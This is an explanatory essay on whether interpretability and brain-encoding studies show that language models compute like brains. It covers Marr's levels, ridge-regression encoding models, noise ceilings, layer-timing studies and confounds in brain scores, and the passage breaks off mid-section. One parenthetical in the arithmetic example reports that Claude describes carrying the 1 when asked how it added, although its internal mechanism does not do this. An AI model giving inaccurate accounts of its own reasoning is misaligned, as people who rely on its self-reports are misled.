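# Can interpretability methods show that neural networks compute like brains?

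## What it would mean for a network to compute like a brain

Large language models are artificial neural networks that take in text and predict how it continues. Neuroscientists have compared the activity inside these networks with brain recordings from people reading or hearing the same text, and they can often predict part of the brain's activity from the model's. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, have found mechanisms they describe in terms borrowed from theories of the brain. Some people in both fields conclude that the two systems compute alike. Whether that follows depends on what "compute alike" means, and people use the phrase for claims of very different strength.

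### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at each token position, which the layers update, is called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to.

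In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and then a feed-forward step transforms the vector at each position separately. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose vector may start with features of both sport and animals. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, attention can remove the animal features. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. The model writes longer text by adding one token and running again.

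An activation is the list of numbers that a network produces at one layer while it processes an input. Anyone who has the network's weights can record every activation exactly, for any input, as often as they like. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron.

### What brain recordings pick up

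Neuroscientists have nothing like this. Their most common tool for locating language in the brain, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), tracks blood oxygen, which changes when nearby neurons become active. The scanner gives one number for each small cube of tissue, called a voxel. Weldon and Olman (2020), in *Forging a path to mesoscopic imaging success*, put the usual voxel at 2 to 4 millimetres a side and the density of grey matter at roughly 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, so a voxel full of grey matter combines the activity of 400,000 to 3.2 million neurons. The signal is also slow, peaking 3 to 6 seconds after the neural activity begins according to *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians, and after 6 to 8 seconds according to Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and human brain*. A speaker says roughly eight to twenty words in that time.

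Magnetoencephalography (MEG) is much faster. Its sensors sit outside the head and measure the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond. But a single neuron's field is too weak to detect at that distance, as *First activity and interactions in thalamus and cortex* explains, so each sensor measures the combined field of a huge number of neurons. Different sources in the brain can produce the same sensor readings, and the estimated locations are accurate to between millimetres and centimetres.

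Implanted electrodes have both millimetre and sub-millisecond resolution. Surgeons place them on or in the cortex, but only in patients who need the operation anyway, and the electrodes cover only a small part of the brain. The finest probes can record single neurons. The Neuropixels probe in *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans* has 384 recording channels, with contact sites about 25 micrometres apart. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* used such probes, among others, in the left prefrontal cortex of awake patients listening to speech. An experimenter can therefore record the whole brain slowly and coarsely, as with fMRI, or a small part of it in detail. fMRI alone can't establish the order of the brain's steps within a single word.

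### Three levels of description

Both fields use a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982) that one has to understand an information-processing device at three levels. He illustrated them with a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the device computes and why. The register adds, because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill (buying nothing costs nothing, and the order of the items doesn't change the total). The middle level is a representation and an algorithm, such as Arabic numerals and the rule of adding the right-hand digits first and carrying when the sum exceeds 9. The bottom level is the hardware. The levels constrain one another only loosely. A child with a pencil may run the same algorithm as the register on different hardware, and even a fixed representation usually allows several algorithms.

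For a language model, the top and bottom levels look easy to describe, since engineers chose the training objective and built the machine. The interesting claims concern the middle level, which researchers have to infer in both language models and brains. Anyone can read a model's program as a series of matrix multiplications, with the vectors as the representation and the run through the layers as the algorithm. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, call this way of applying Marr's levels trivial. It is equivalent to saying that the brain works by neurons firing, and it leaves open what the vectors stand for and what the multiplications achieve.

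### Four claims of increasing strength

At least four claims go under the one phrase:

1. *Correspondence*: model activity statistically predicts or resembles brain activity.
2. *Shared representation*: both systems encode the same distinctions among inputs in a similar arrangement.
3. *Shared functional organisation*: both systems divide their work into parts that play the same causal roles.
4. *Shared algorithm*: both systems go through the same steps on the same intermediate quantities.

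Take two machines that both answer 95 when given 36 + 59. One adds in columns: 6 + 9 is 15, write 5, carry 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 is 9. The other works the way Claude 3.5 Haiku does according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). One path estimates the rough size of the sum while a parallel path works out the last digit exactly, and the two then combine. An estimate anywhere in the nineties, together with a final 5, leaves only 95. Nothing carries a 1. (When a user asks Claude how it got the answer, the reply describes carrying the 1, so the model's own account is a poor guide to its algorithm.)

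Suppose an engineer attaches sensors to both machines and runs thousands of sums. If each machine draws more current for larger numbers, readings from one will predict readings from the other. This is correspondence, and a machine that multiplied instead of adding could show it too. Shared representation requires both machines to make the same information explicit. For instance, both might store the last digit separately from the rest, so that 36 and 56 share one part of their representation and 36 and 37 share the other. A machine that stored numbers in binary would not share this representation. Shared functional organisation also requires the representations to play the same causal role in both machines, since a machine might store the last digit and never use it. If they do, breaking the part that handles last digits should make the last digit of the answer wrong in both machines.

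At this coarse level of description, the column adder and the Claude-like adder share a functional organisation but not an algorithm. The column adder forms a carried 1. The Claude-like adder never does, and it also estimates the whole sum, which the column adder doesn't need. The four claims are ordered by how much they assert, but a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. For example, two machines could divide the work identically and write their digits in codes that have nothing in common.

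Neural networks can do the same task and represent their inputs in the same way, yet use different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) describes small networks that do modular addition, as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. The networks place each number *a* on a circle, at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* is a fixed frequency. To add *a* and *b*, some networks use the Clock algorithm, which multiplies coordinates to add the two angles, giving (cos *w*(*a*+*b*), sin *w*(*a*+*b*)). Others use the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points. The average lies inside the circle, on the line through the centre at angle *w*(*a*+*b*)/2, and the network works out which pair of opposite slices it falls in. This requires an absolute value but no multiplication of the inputs.

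*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), however, finds that both kinds of network carry out the same more abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also questions how different the two are. Both views can be right, because whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how finely their steps are described. Described coarsely enough, any two systems that add share the algorithm "take two numbers, return their sum", but this only states what they compute, which is Marr's top level. Anyone who claims that a model and a brain share an algorithm therefore has to specify the intermediate quantities.

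### Reading, comparing and intervening

The simplest way to study the activity of a network or a brain is to try to recover a chosen property from it. In networks, researchers do this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations. Given the activations for "The cat meows for dinner", for example, a probe might have to label the words as determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about parts of speech. Davies and Khakzar repeat a standard concern that a powerful enough probe can memorise the task by itself, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the model. Neuroscientists call the same technique decoding. Weldon and Olman cite studies that used ordinary fMRI of the visual cortex to recover the orientation of what a person was seeing. Probing both systems can provide evidence that they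 encode the same distinctions, which is part of sharing a representation, but not that either system uses those distinctions.

Researchers can also compare activity in the two systems directly. An encoding model is a regression, usually linear, that predicts brain activity from a network's activations. Similarity measures test whether inputs that produce similar activity in one system also do so in the other. These methods establish correspondence, and with good controls they can support the claim that the two systems share representations, but they can't by themselves show that the systems use the same algorithm. Tosato, Notsawo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lost in Translation* that GPT-style transformers, BERT-style transformers (which learn to fill in masked words) and older recurrent networks all correlate with brain activity, and that researchers disagree about which does best.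 These networks process text so differently that they can hardly all be following the brain's steps, unless those steps are described very loosely.

Testing the two stronger claims requires an intervention, which means changing an activation while the network runs and observing the effect on the output. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, found an internal stage that represented Texas, and replaced it with California. The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model was using the intermediate step. Lesions and electrical stimulation are the counterparts in brains. Tosato and colleagues write that comparable effects of such disturbances in models and brains would suggest that the two are algorithmically equivalent. That conclusion seems too strong, because the two adding machines also respond comparably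 when the engineer breaks their last-digit parts, even though their algorithms differ. The effects would have to match for each intermediate quantity, and an intervention on the model alone doesn't provide evidence about the brain.

Interventions can also mislead. Quanta Magazine describes "self-repair", in which other components take over when researchers switch one off, so an important component can seem to do nothing. Researchers can record and change everything in a language model, yet they still have no single agreed account of how these models add two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models place numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the Clock algorithm. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a "bag of heuristics", made of neurons that each respond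 to a simple condition, such as one of the numbers falling in a certain range. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how Llama 3.1 8B adds on several circles in parallel, one for each of several remainders. The model uses the same mechanism for months, computing six months after August as 8 + 6 = 14, which gives February. Goodfire's researchers confirmed this by steering the circles, though at many times their natural strength, and they call the story "compelling, but incomplete". These accounts may be partly compatible.

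### The differences everyone grants

Everyone in this debate agrees that brains and neural networks are built differently. Neurons communicate by brief electrical spikes and are connected in many loops, while a transformer multiplies numbers on a chip and makes one feedforward pass for each token. Language models learn by predicting tokens across enormous bodies of text, while people learn to speak from far less language, in the company of other people. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) adds that engineers have selected today's models, over many generations, for doing well at language, and that the models' learning biases differ from human ones.

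The absence of spikes is a difference in hardware. It can't settle whether a network computes like a brain, because different hardware can run the same algorithm, as in Marr's example of a child and a cash register both doing addition. The absence of loops matters more, since it limits which steps can follow which. But a loop that runs a fixed number of times can be laid out as successive layers, and each new token starts another pass that can draw on the earlier ones. The model still can't run an algorithm that needs more rounds within one pass than it has layers.

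How a system was trained is a separate question from what procedure it uses, but training can affect the procedure. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that GPT-4, now an old model, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in text. A person counting one letter at a time has no reason to make that kind of error. Marr gave such evidence a lot of weight because different algorithms fail in different ways, and he urged "extreme caution" about inferring algorithms from neural recordings. These differences in errors therefore make a shared algorithm less likely but don't rule it out.

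### The main positions

Universality is the thesis that brains and networks all converge on the same representations, whatever their architecture or task; *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) sets it out in order to rethink it. Some researchers go further and take a model's success at predicting brain activity as a sign that the two share computations as well. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious. They accept that models capture dimensions relevant to human language, but want behavioural, temporal, causal and biological evidence before anyone makes stronger claims about mechanism. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) raises a more sceptical question: if a network could solve a task by any algorithm imaginable, why would it use the brain's?

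The newest position is based on functional organisation. Gurnee and colleagues report that Claude has something that works like a global workspace, though they attribute only some of the brain's architecture to it. In one theory of the brain, a global workspace is a limited-capacity store that broadcasts its contents to many specialised processors. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare the finding with the human workspace and see "several points of close similarity".

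## The case that predicting brain activity shows shared computation

A language model's activations can predict part of a listener's brain activity. Some of the researchers who established this think it is also evidence of shared computation, because the models that predict words best tend to predict brain activity best. According to *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, this suggests that giving models the goal of predicting words "suffices to make them converge to brain-like computations". *Brain-AI convergence* makes the stronger claim that the convergence is "primarily at the algorithmic level", and notes that engineers arrived at next-word prediction without borrowing it from neuroscience. But a shared goal of predicting words is a similarity in what the two systems learn to do, which belongs to Marr's computational level, above the algorithmic one, so a claim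 about algorithms has to rest on the brain recordings.

### How an encoding model works

The experimenter records a person's brain activity while they read or hear a text, runs the same text through the model and saves the activations of one layer. The activations form a table *X*, with a row for each word or sentence and a column for each number in the activation. The recordings form a second table *Y*, with the same rows and a column for each voxel, electrode or sensor. To account for the timing of the brain's response, Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, fitted a separate MEG regression at each moment after a word appeared. For the slower fMRI signal, they entered each word's activations at five delays, from 2 to 10 seconds.

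The regression looks for a table of weights *W* that brings *XW* as close as possible to *Y*. A layer can have more columns than the experiment has rows, and an ordinary regression could then match the data perfectly, noise included. Ridge regression discourages this by penalising large weights. It minimises

‖*Y* − *XW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

and the solution is

*W* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*Y*

where *I* is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at zero this is ordinary regression, and as λ grows the weights shrink towards zero. The experimenter picks the λ that works best in trial runs within the training data.

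The formula is deliberately simple because a very flexible mapping, like a probe that is too powerful, could predict brain activity even if the model contributed nothing. A weighted sum can use only information that the layer already holds in what Caucheteux and King call linearly readable form, meaning roughly that a single neuron could pick it up without further processing.

In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) fitted the weights on 80% of the sentences, then tested them by predicting the brain's responses to the other 20% and computing the correlation between predicted and recorded responses. They did this five times, holding out a different fifth of the sentences each time.

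Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because part of any recording is unrelated to the text. Schrimpf and colleagues estimated the highest achievable correlation, called the noise ceiling, by predicting one participant's responses from those of the others and extrapolating to an infinite number of other participants. The brain score is the model's correlation divided by this ceiling.

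Suppose a model's predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.30, and the ceiling is 0.50. The brain score is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. The share of variance that a prediction explains is the square of the correlation, so the model explains 0.30² = 9% of the total variance. The best possible model would explain 0.50² = 25%, so this one explains 9/25 = 36% of the explainable variance, not the 60% that the brain score might suggest.

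The ceiling is an estimate and can be too low. In Caucheteux and King's fMRI data, a middle layer of a transformer reached an average correlation of 0.048 against a ceiling of 0.060. In their MEG data, it reached 0.041 against a ceiling of 0.020, which would give a brain score of about 2. Presumably the estimate can be too low because it relies on other people's recordings, which contain noise that a model's activations don't.

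### The founding studies

Researchers related language statistics to brain activity well before large language models. As Zhang and colleagues recount, early studies used n-gram models, which estimate a word's probability from the few words before it, and found that less expected words produced different brain responses. Schrimpf and colleagues borrowed a more ambitious method from vision research. In that field, networks that recognised objects better also predicted activity in the visual cortex better, which many researchers took as evidence that the visual cortex works somewhat like those networks.

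They tested 43 language models, from fixed word vectors to recurrent networks and transformers, on three existing datasets. In the first, ten people read short passages during fMRI. In the second, five patients read 52 sentences word by word while electrodes on the surface of the cortex recorded brain activity (electrocorticography, or ECoG). In the third, five people listened to stories during fMRI. The analysis used only data from the language network, a set of mostly left-sided frontal and temporal areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonwords.

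The best model, GPT2-XL, reached close to 100% of the noise ceiling on the passages and the ECoG data, and 32% on the stories. The ceilings themselves were low, at correlations of 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20 respectively. Reaching the ceiling therefore means explaining only about 10% of the total variance on the passages and about 3% on the ECoG data. On the stories, GPT2-XL explained less than half a percent. Models that did well on one dataset tended to do well on the others, so the low ceilings don't make the results spurious. But a model can match everything predictable in these recordings even though the recordings miss most of what the brain is doing.

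Schrimpf and colleagues measured correspondence between the models and the brain. They concluded that the brain's language system, like the models, is optimised for prediction, which is a claim about Marr's top level. They also proposed the models as "viable hypotheses" for how neural tissue carries out this prediction. That would mean the brain and the models share an algorithm, but they offered this as a hypothesis to be tested and added that nobody yet knew which parts of a model match which parts of the language network.

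Ready-made models differ in size, design and training text at once, so comparing 43 of them can't easily show which difference matters. Caucheteux and King avoided this problem by training 36 small transformers on the same Dutch Wikipedia text and saving each at about 100 stages of training. They compared the resulting 3,600 networks with fMRI and MEG recordings of 102 people reading Dutch sentences. Across these networks, accuracy at predicting words correlated with the match to the brain recordings at 0.77 for MEG and 0.57 for fMRI. This accuracy mattered more to the match than any other property they examined, including size and amount of training.

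The pattern did not hold for the very best predictors. Among transformers trained to predict the next word, the fMRI match peaked in networks that predicted 32% of words correctly and was significantly lower in those that predicted 46% correctly. Caucheteux and King suspected that predicting words is not quite the purpose of the brain's language areas. They concluded that the networks converge "at least partially" on brain-like representations, which is a claim about shared representation rather than shared computation.

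In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) looked for direct evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words. They had volunteers guess every word of a 30-minute podcast from the words before it. They were right 28% of the time, and how predictable the volunteers found each word correlated at 0.79 with GPT-2's estimates. Nine epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes then listened to the podcast without being asked to guess. Each word's vector predicted the patients' brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before the word began.

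Neighbouring words are related, so activity before a word might only reflect the previous one. The most informative comparison used words that GPT-2 predicted incorrectly. The patients' brain activity matched GPT-2's incorrect prediction before such a word began, and the word they actually heard afterwards. Activity was also higher for words to which GPT-2 had assigned a lower probability, most strongly about 400 milliseconds after the word began. GPT-2's activations, which change with context, predicted activity significantly at 208 electrodes in the left hemisphere, compared with 160 for vectors that stay the same for a word in every context.

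Goldstein and colleagues drew three shared "computational principles" from this: brains and models predict the next word before it arrives, compare the prediction with the actual word, and represent words in context. The third is a shared representation. The first two are steps, so they amount to a very coarse outline of a shared algorithm, though the researchers say explicitly that brains and models need not "implement these computations in a similar way". The comparison step is the weakest part of the analogy. Surprise drives GPT-2's learning during training, but when the trained model processes a podcast, researchers calculate the surprise from its output, and the network itself does not have to calculate it.

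### What the link to word prediction shows

The argument from these studies is that the match between networks and brains is too selective to be a coincidence. If a network matched the brain only because it gave a regression many variables to fit, we would not expect its brain score to track its skill at one particular task. Yet in Schrimpf and colleagues' comparison, brain scores correlated with next-word prediction at 0.44 and showed no reliable relation to performance on a set of other language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Brain scores also correlated at 0.65 with how well the models predicted people's reading times. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) compares the convergence to the independent evolution of wings in bats and birds.

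The comparison with wings can also support the opposing view, since bat and bird wings are built differently. Brains and networks under the same pressure to predict words could reach similar results by different means. The correlation could also arise because a network has to learn many regularities of language to predict words well, from parts of speech to topics, and any of these might match brain activity. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* develops this alternative. Even untrained networks predict brain activity better than chance, which adds to the doubt about shared computation.

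Schrimpf and colleagues and Caucheteux and King both found that a model's intermediate layers predict brain activity better than its first and last layers. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026) reports the same for Whisper, a speech model, in people listening to natural speech. If brains and models matched because both are predicting, the layers nearest the model's output, where the prediction takes shape, should match best instead.

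*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) links how well a layer predicts brain activity to the layer's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its activations vary. For a language model with 13 billion parameters, the correlation between the two was about 0.7 in each of two fMRI participants, among the parts of the brain that the models predicted well. For a small speech model, the correlation was slightly negative. At least in language models, the best match to the brain seems to come from the rich description of the text that a model builds before making a prediction. This is better evidence that models and brains share a representation than that they share a process of prediction.

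### The order of layers and the order of brain responses

Researchers can fit a separate regression to each layer of a network and see how its match to brain activity changes with depth. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) calls this a standard tool. With recordings that have high time resolution, researchers can also measure when each layer matches best. These timing comparisons have produced the strongest recent evidence for shared computation.

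Raugel and colleagues used MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks, and ran the same text through 22 language models. They took activations from nine layers of each model, spaced evenly from 10% to 90% of its depth. They then used regression to predict each layer's activations from the MEG signals, the reverse of an encoding model. A layer's score rises when the brain signal begins to carry the information found in that layer. They correlated the time at which each layer's score peaked with the layer's depth. A correlation of 1 would mean that the peak times fall exactly on a straight line, with deeper layers peaking later.

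Averaged over nine of the models, the correlation was 0.99. GPT2-XL, the oldest, had the lowest correlation, at 0.85. The order also appeared in two models that aren't standard transformers and carry context forward in a running state, as a brain presumably does. Untrained versions of the models didn't show the order. In a family of models that differ only in size, the correlation rose from a non-significant 0.44 at 14 million parameters to 0.96 at 12 billion. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose from 0.19 when the model received one word at a time to 0.93 with 1,000 words of context. The order held for both the most and the least predictable words, so successful prediction can't fully explain it.

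Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and models "don't just share similar representations, but a similar computational path too". They are claiming that the two share an algorithm, in the sense that both go through similar intermediate representations in the same order.

Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, used implanted electrodes and found a similar order within single brain areas. They returned to the podcast recordings and fitted an ordinary encoding model for each of GPT2-XL's 48 layers. In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, layer depth and peak time correlated at 0.85 for words that GPT2-XL predicted correctly. At the temporal pole the correlation was 0.93, with the first layer peaking about 100 milliseconds before the word began and the last about 400 milliseconds after. They saw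 no clear order in an area close to the early auditory cortex.

GPT2-XL's layers showed a significantly stronger order than 10,000 sets of artificial layers, which the researchers made by blending the model's first and last layers in different proportions. The comparison tested a trivial explanation for the order, that early layers represent the previous word, late layers the current word, and the layers between them a blend of the two. Hand-built features for sounds, word parts, syntax and meaning, the levels of a traditional linguistic analysis, predicted brain activity less well and didn't reproduce its timing, though other versions of such features might do better.

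Goldstein and colleagues (2025) also claim that the "internal computational sequences" of the model and the brain converge, although the model's sequence runs through a stack of layers and the brain's unfolds over time in one place. They suggest that a network with loops may fit the cortex better, which is still compatible with a shared algorithm.

The two adding machines show why timing is better evidence than a single score. The column adder computes the last digit before it starts on the tens, while the Claude-like adder computes the last digit and the rough total at the same time. Sensors that record timing can detect this difference, but one reading of the current per sum can't. A brain score is like the single reading. It usually comes from a model's best layer, and it would stay the same if the earlier layers produced that layer's representation in a completely different way.

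In contrast, the order in time isn't fitted, because each layer gets its own regression, which uses neither the layer's depth nor the other layers' timing. A high prediction score also doesn't seem to guarantee that a model's steps follow the same order as the brain's. In Raugel and colleagues' study, BERT and RoBERTa, which use the words on both sides of a given word, matched the MEG data about as well as the other models did, but their layers showed no significant order.

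Still, the correlation of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it comes from only nine points and they aren't independent. Each layer of a transformer makes a limited change to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers resemble each other and their peak times are likely to drift smoothly in one direction or the other. The correlation also doesn't measure how long anything takes, so it would be the same if the brain took twice as long between stages. And some of the order may be unavoidable, since any system has to identify a word before it can work out what the word means in a particular sentence. The finding counts against algorithms that do these things in a different order, but it doesn't show how either system gets from one stage to the next.

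### What happens as models improve

If learning to predict words is what makes models resemble the brain, more training should keep improving the match. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues tested this in *From Language to Cognition* (2025) with eight models from the Pythia family, which has public copies saved throughout training. They compared the models with five sets of brain recordings at 34 stages, from the untrained network to about 300 billion tokens. In each model they used only a small set of units that respond more to sentences than to a control. When neighbouring sentences from one passage are in both the training and test data, the regression can use what they have in common, so the researchers made the test harder than in the early studies by holding out whole topics or stories. On the passages from the 2021 study, this halved the trained models' raw scores.

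The match to the brain stayed near its untrained level for the first 128 million tokens, rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion and levelled off. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared this curve with two kinds of skill. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules of language, which they measured with grammar tests such as choosing between "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". Functional competence is the use of language to reason about the world, and it kept improving long after the brain match stopped rising. The match followed formal competence significantly more closely than functional competence.

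The models' match to brain activity was strongly linked to their skill at word prediction only up to about 2 billion training tokens. After that, they kept getting better at predicting words without matching the brain any better. Their fit to human reading times also diverged from their match to brain activity, and in the larger models the two were negatively correlated late in training.

AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore claim only a limited shared representation. They argue that the language network mainly encodes the formal structure of language, and that models come to encode this structure early in training. Later in training, they argue, models that predict words better than people do seem to rely on different mechanisms from human readers, which is nearly the opposite of the usual claim. This inference is no more direct than the earlier ones, because it also infers mechanisms from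 correlations. The plateau may partly reflect which brain areas the researchers studied. People with damage confined to their language areas can often still reason and do arithmetic, so a model learning to reason might be growing more similar to brain areas outside the language network.

The result still weakens the founding argument. Most of the models in the 2021 comparison were weak by later standards, and among weak models, better word prediction may largely have meant better grammar. However, Schrimpf and colleagues found that brain scores were unrelated to performance on several tasks, including judgments of grammaticality, which doesn't fit this explanation. The difference may be due to method, since they trained an extra classifier on each model, whereas the later study used the probabilities that the models gave to each sentence. The later study, of which Martin Schrimpf is a senior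 author, also finds that current models fall well short of the noise ceiling.

The two strongest recent studies disagree about whether larger models match the brain better. Raugel and colleagues found that larger Pythia models do, but that size adds little beyond a certain point. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model did hardly better than a 3-billion-parameter one. AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested Pythia models and found that size doesn't reliably predict the match once every model contributes the same number of features. The number of features can't fully explain the disagreement, because Raugel and colleagues had also reduced every layer to 50 numbers. The studies also used different recordings and ran their regressions in opposite directions, and nobody has yet shown which of these differences is responsible.

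## The case that prediction shows only shared information

Many researchers accept that language models predict brain activity but deny that this is evidence of shared computation. On their view, a model and a listener's brain respond to the same properties of the text, such as what its words mean or how long they are, so an experimenter can predict one from the other even if they process the text in different ways. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this alternative as "overlapping statistical or semantic structure present in natural language".

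Suppose a voxel's response to each sentence is *as* plus noise, and one of the numbers in a model's activation is *bs*, where *s* is the sentence's length and *a* and *b* are nonzero constants. A regression will multiply that number by *a*/*b* and predict the voxel's response as accurately as the noise allows. The same would happen if *s* were some aspect of the sentence's meaning. In both cases, the regression contains no information about how the brain or the model computed *s*.

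The significance of a match between a model and a brain depends on which property *s* is. If both encode what words mean, they share an interesting representation, but if both only register how many words have gone by, they correspond without sharing much of interest. Most of the dispute is therefore about which properties produce the brain scores.

### A text model that predicts the auditory cortex

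In the clearest example, language models trained only on written text can predict activity where they should fail, in the parts of the auditory cortex that process the basic sounds of speech. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, explains this as a "statistical trap". Words with more letters usually have more sounds, so the model's encoding of the letters predicts the auditory cortex's response to the sounds.

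Toneva doesn't name the experiment, but it appears to be the one in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* (Oota, Çelik and colleagues, 2023), which Toneva co-authored. The researchers used fMRI recordings of six people who had both read and listened to the same stories. To remove a property from a model, they fitted a regression that predicted the model's activations from that property, then subtracted the predictions. One such property was the number of letters in the words presented during each two-second scan. The remaining activations have no linear trace of the property, so an encoding model, which is also linear, can no longer use it to predict brain activity.

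Removing low-level properties of the text eliminated almost all of the text models' match to the early auditory cortex. Of these properties, the number of letters had the largest effect. Toneva writes that the model's ability to predict the auditory cortex "immediately vanished" after the researchers disrupted its knowledge of word length. This simplifies the paper a little, because it attributes the match to low-level text properties in general, and the number of letters per scan depends on how fast the speaker talks as well as on word length.

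In the brain's language areas, however, the text models in the same experiment kept most of their match. Removing the number of letters from BERT's activations reduced its match there by at most 20%. (Models trained on speech kept part of their match to the auditory cortex but lost all of it in the language areas.) So word length can't be the general explanation of why text models predict the brain.

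However, Oota and colleagues could only remove properties they had thought of. Toneva points out that they caught the problem because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. Nobody knows as well what the language areas respond to, so a match that survives the removal of every property researchers can list might still depend on one they missed.

### Neighbouring sentences in the training and test data

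Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) held out individual sentences, so a four-sentence passage would usually have some sentences in the training data and others in the test data. This shuffled split is a problem because fMRI signals change slowly, and scans taken close together resemble each other partly for reasons unrelated to the text. If a regression can identify which passage a test sentence came from, it can predict the response to that sentence from the average response to the passage's training sentences.

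Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, built a model that encodes only which sentences are near each other in the same passage. They started from a table with one row and one column for each sentence, with a 1 where a sentence's row meets its own column and 0 everywhere else. Then they blurred the 1s across neighbouring sentences of the same passage. The row for the second sentence of a four-sentence passage might become (0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0), with zeros for all the other passages. Only sentences from the same passage have similar vectors, and the table contains no information about any word.

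With shuffled splits, this table predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL in both experiments of the passage dataset, and it accounted for 82% and 63% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. Contiguous splits hold out whole passages, so the table scores zero because the columns for a test passage contained only zeros during training. GPT2-XL still predicted the passage data under contiguous splits, but it did no better than chance on the dataset of spoken stories.

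Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, had reported a similar drop, from about 0.35 to about 0.10, when they split the data by passage instead of by sentence. They noted that part of the drop could occur because a regression has a harder task when it has never seen a topic. Sentences in one passage are about the same thing, so the blurred table probably captures some effects of language as well, and the size of the drop doesn't measure the artefact alone. But we can't use a shuffled score to distinguish a model that represents what a passage means from a table that records where the passage begins and ends.

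The choice of split also changes which layers seem most like the brain. In the passage dataset, shuffled splits favoured GPT2-XL's first and last layers, while contiguous splits favoured the middle ones. Across layers, scores from the two methods correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. Contiguous splits are the better method, so this dataset supports the common finding that middle layers match the brain best.

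### Sentence length, position and word meaning

Feghhi and colleagues then used contiguous splits to ask how much of the remaining score requires a language model at all. They compared the variance explained by a set of simple features, by GPT2-XL, and by the two together. The share of GPT2-XL's success that the simple features account for is

1 − (*R*²<sub>both</sub> − *R*²<sub>simple</sub>) / *R*²<sub>GPT2-XL</sub>

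Suppose GPT2-XL explains 4.0% of the variance, the simple features explain 3.5%, and both together explain 4.3%. GPT2-XL then explains 0.8 percentage points that the simple features don't, which is 20% of its 4.0. The simple features account for the other 80%.

Untrained networks, whose weights are still random, can predict brain activity. Feghhi and colleagues found that two features, the number of words in a sentence and the sentence's place in the passage, account for 98% of untrained GPT2-XL's success in one experiment and 100% in the other. Schrimpf and colleagues had suggested that untrained networks might succeed because the transformer architecture itself favours brain-like computation.

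A random network encodes sentence length and position without processing language. A nonlinear step in its first layer turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average, which gives every token's vector a small positive offset. The researchers summed the token vectors in each sentence, so a sentence of twelve tokens has about twice the offset of a sentence of six. GPT-2 also adds a particular vector at each position in the text. These vectors are random before training but the same for every passage, so the third sentences of different passages get somewhat similar vectors.

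For the trained model, Feghhi and colleagues added features one group at a time, from the simplest to the most complex. These included static word vectors, which ignore context, and word-sense vectors, which distinguish, for example, a rodent mouse from a computer mouse. They represented sentence structure by averaging GPT2-XL's activations over 100 sentences with the same grammar but different content words.

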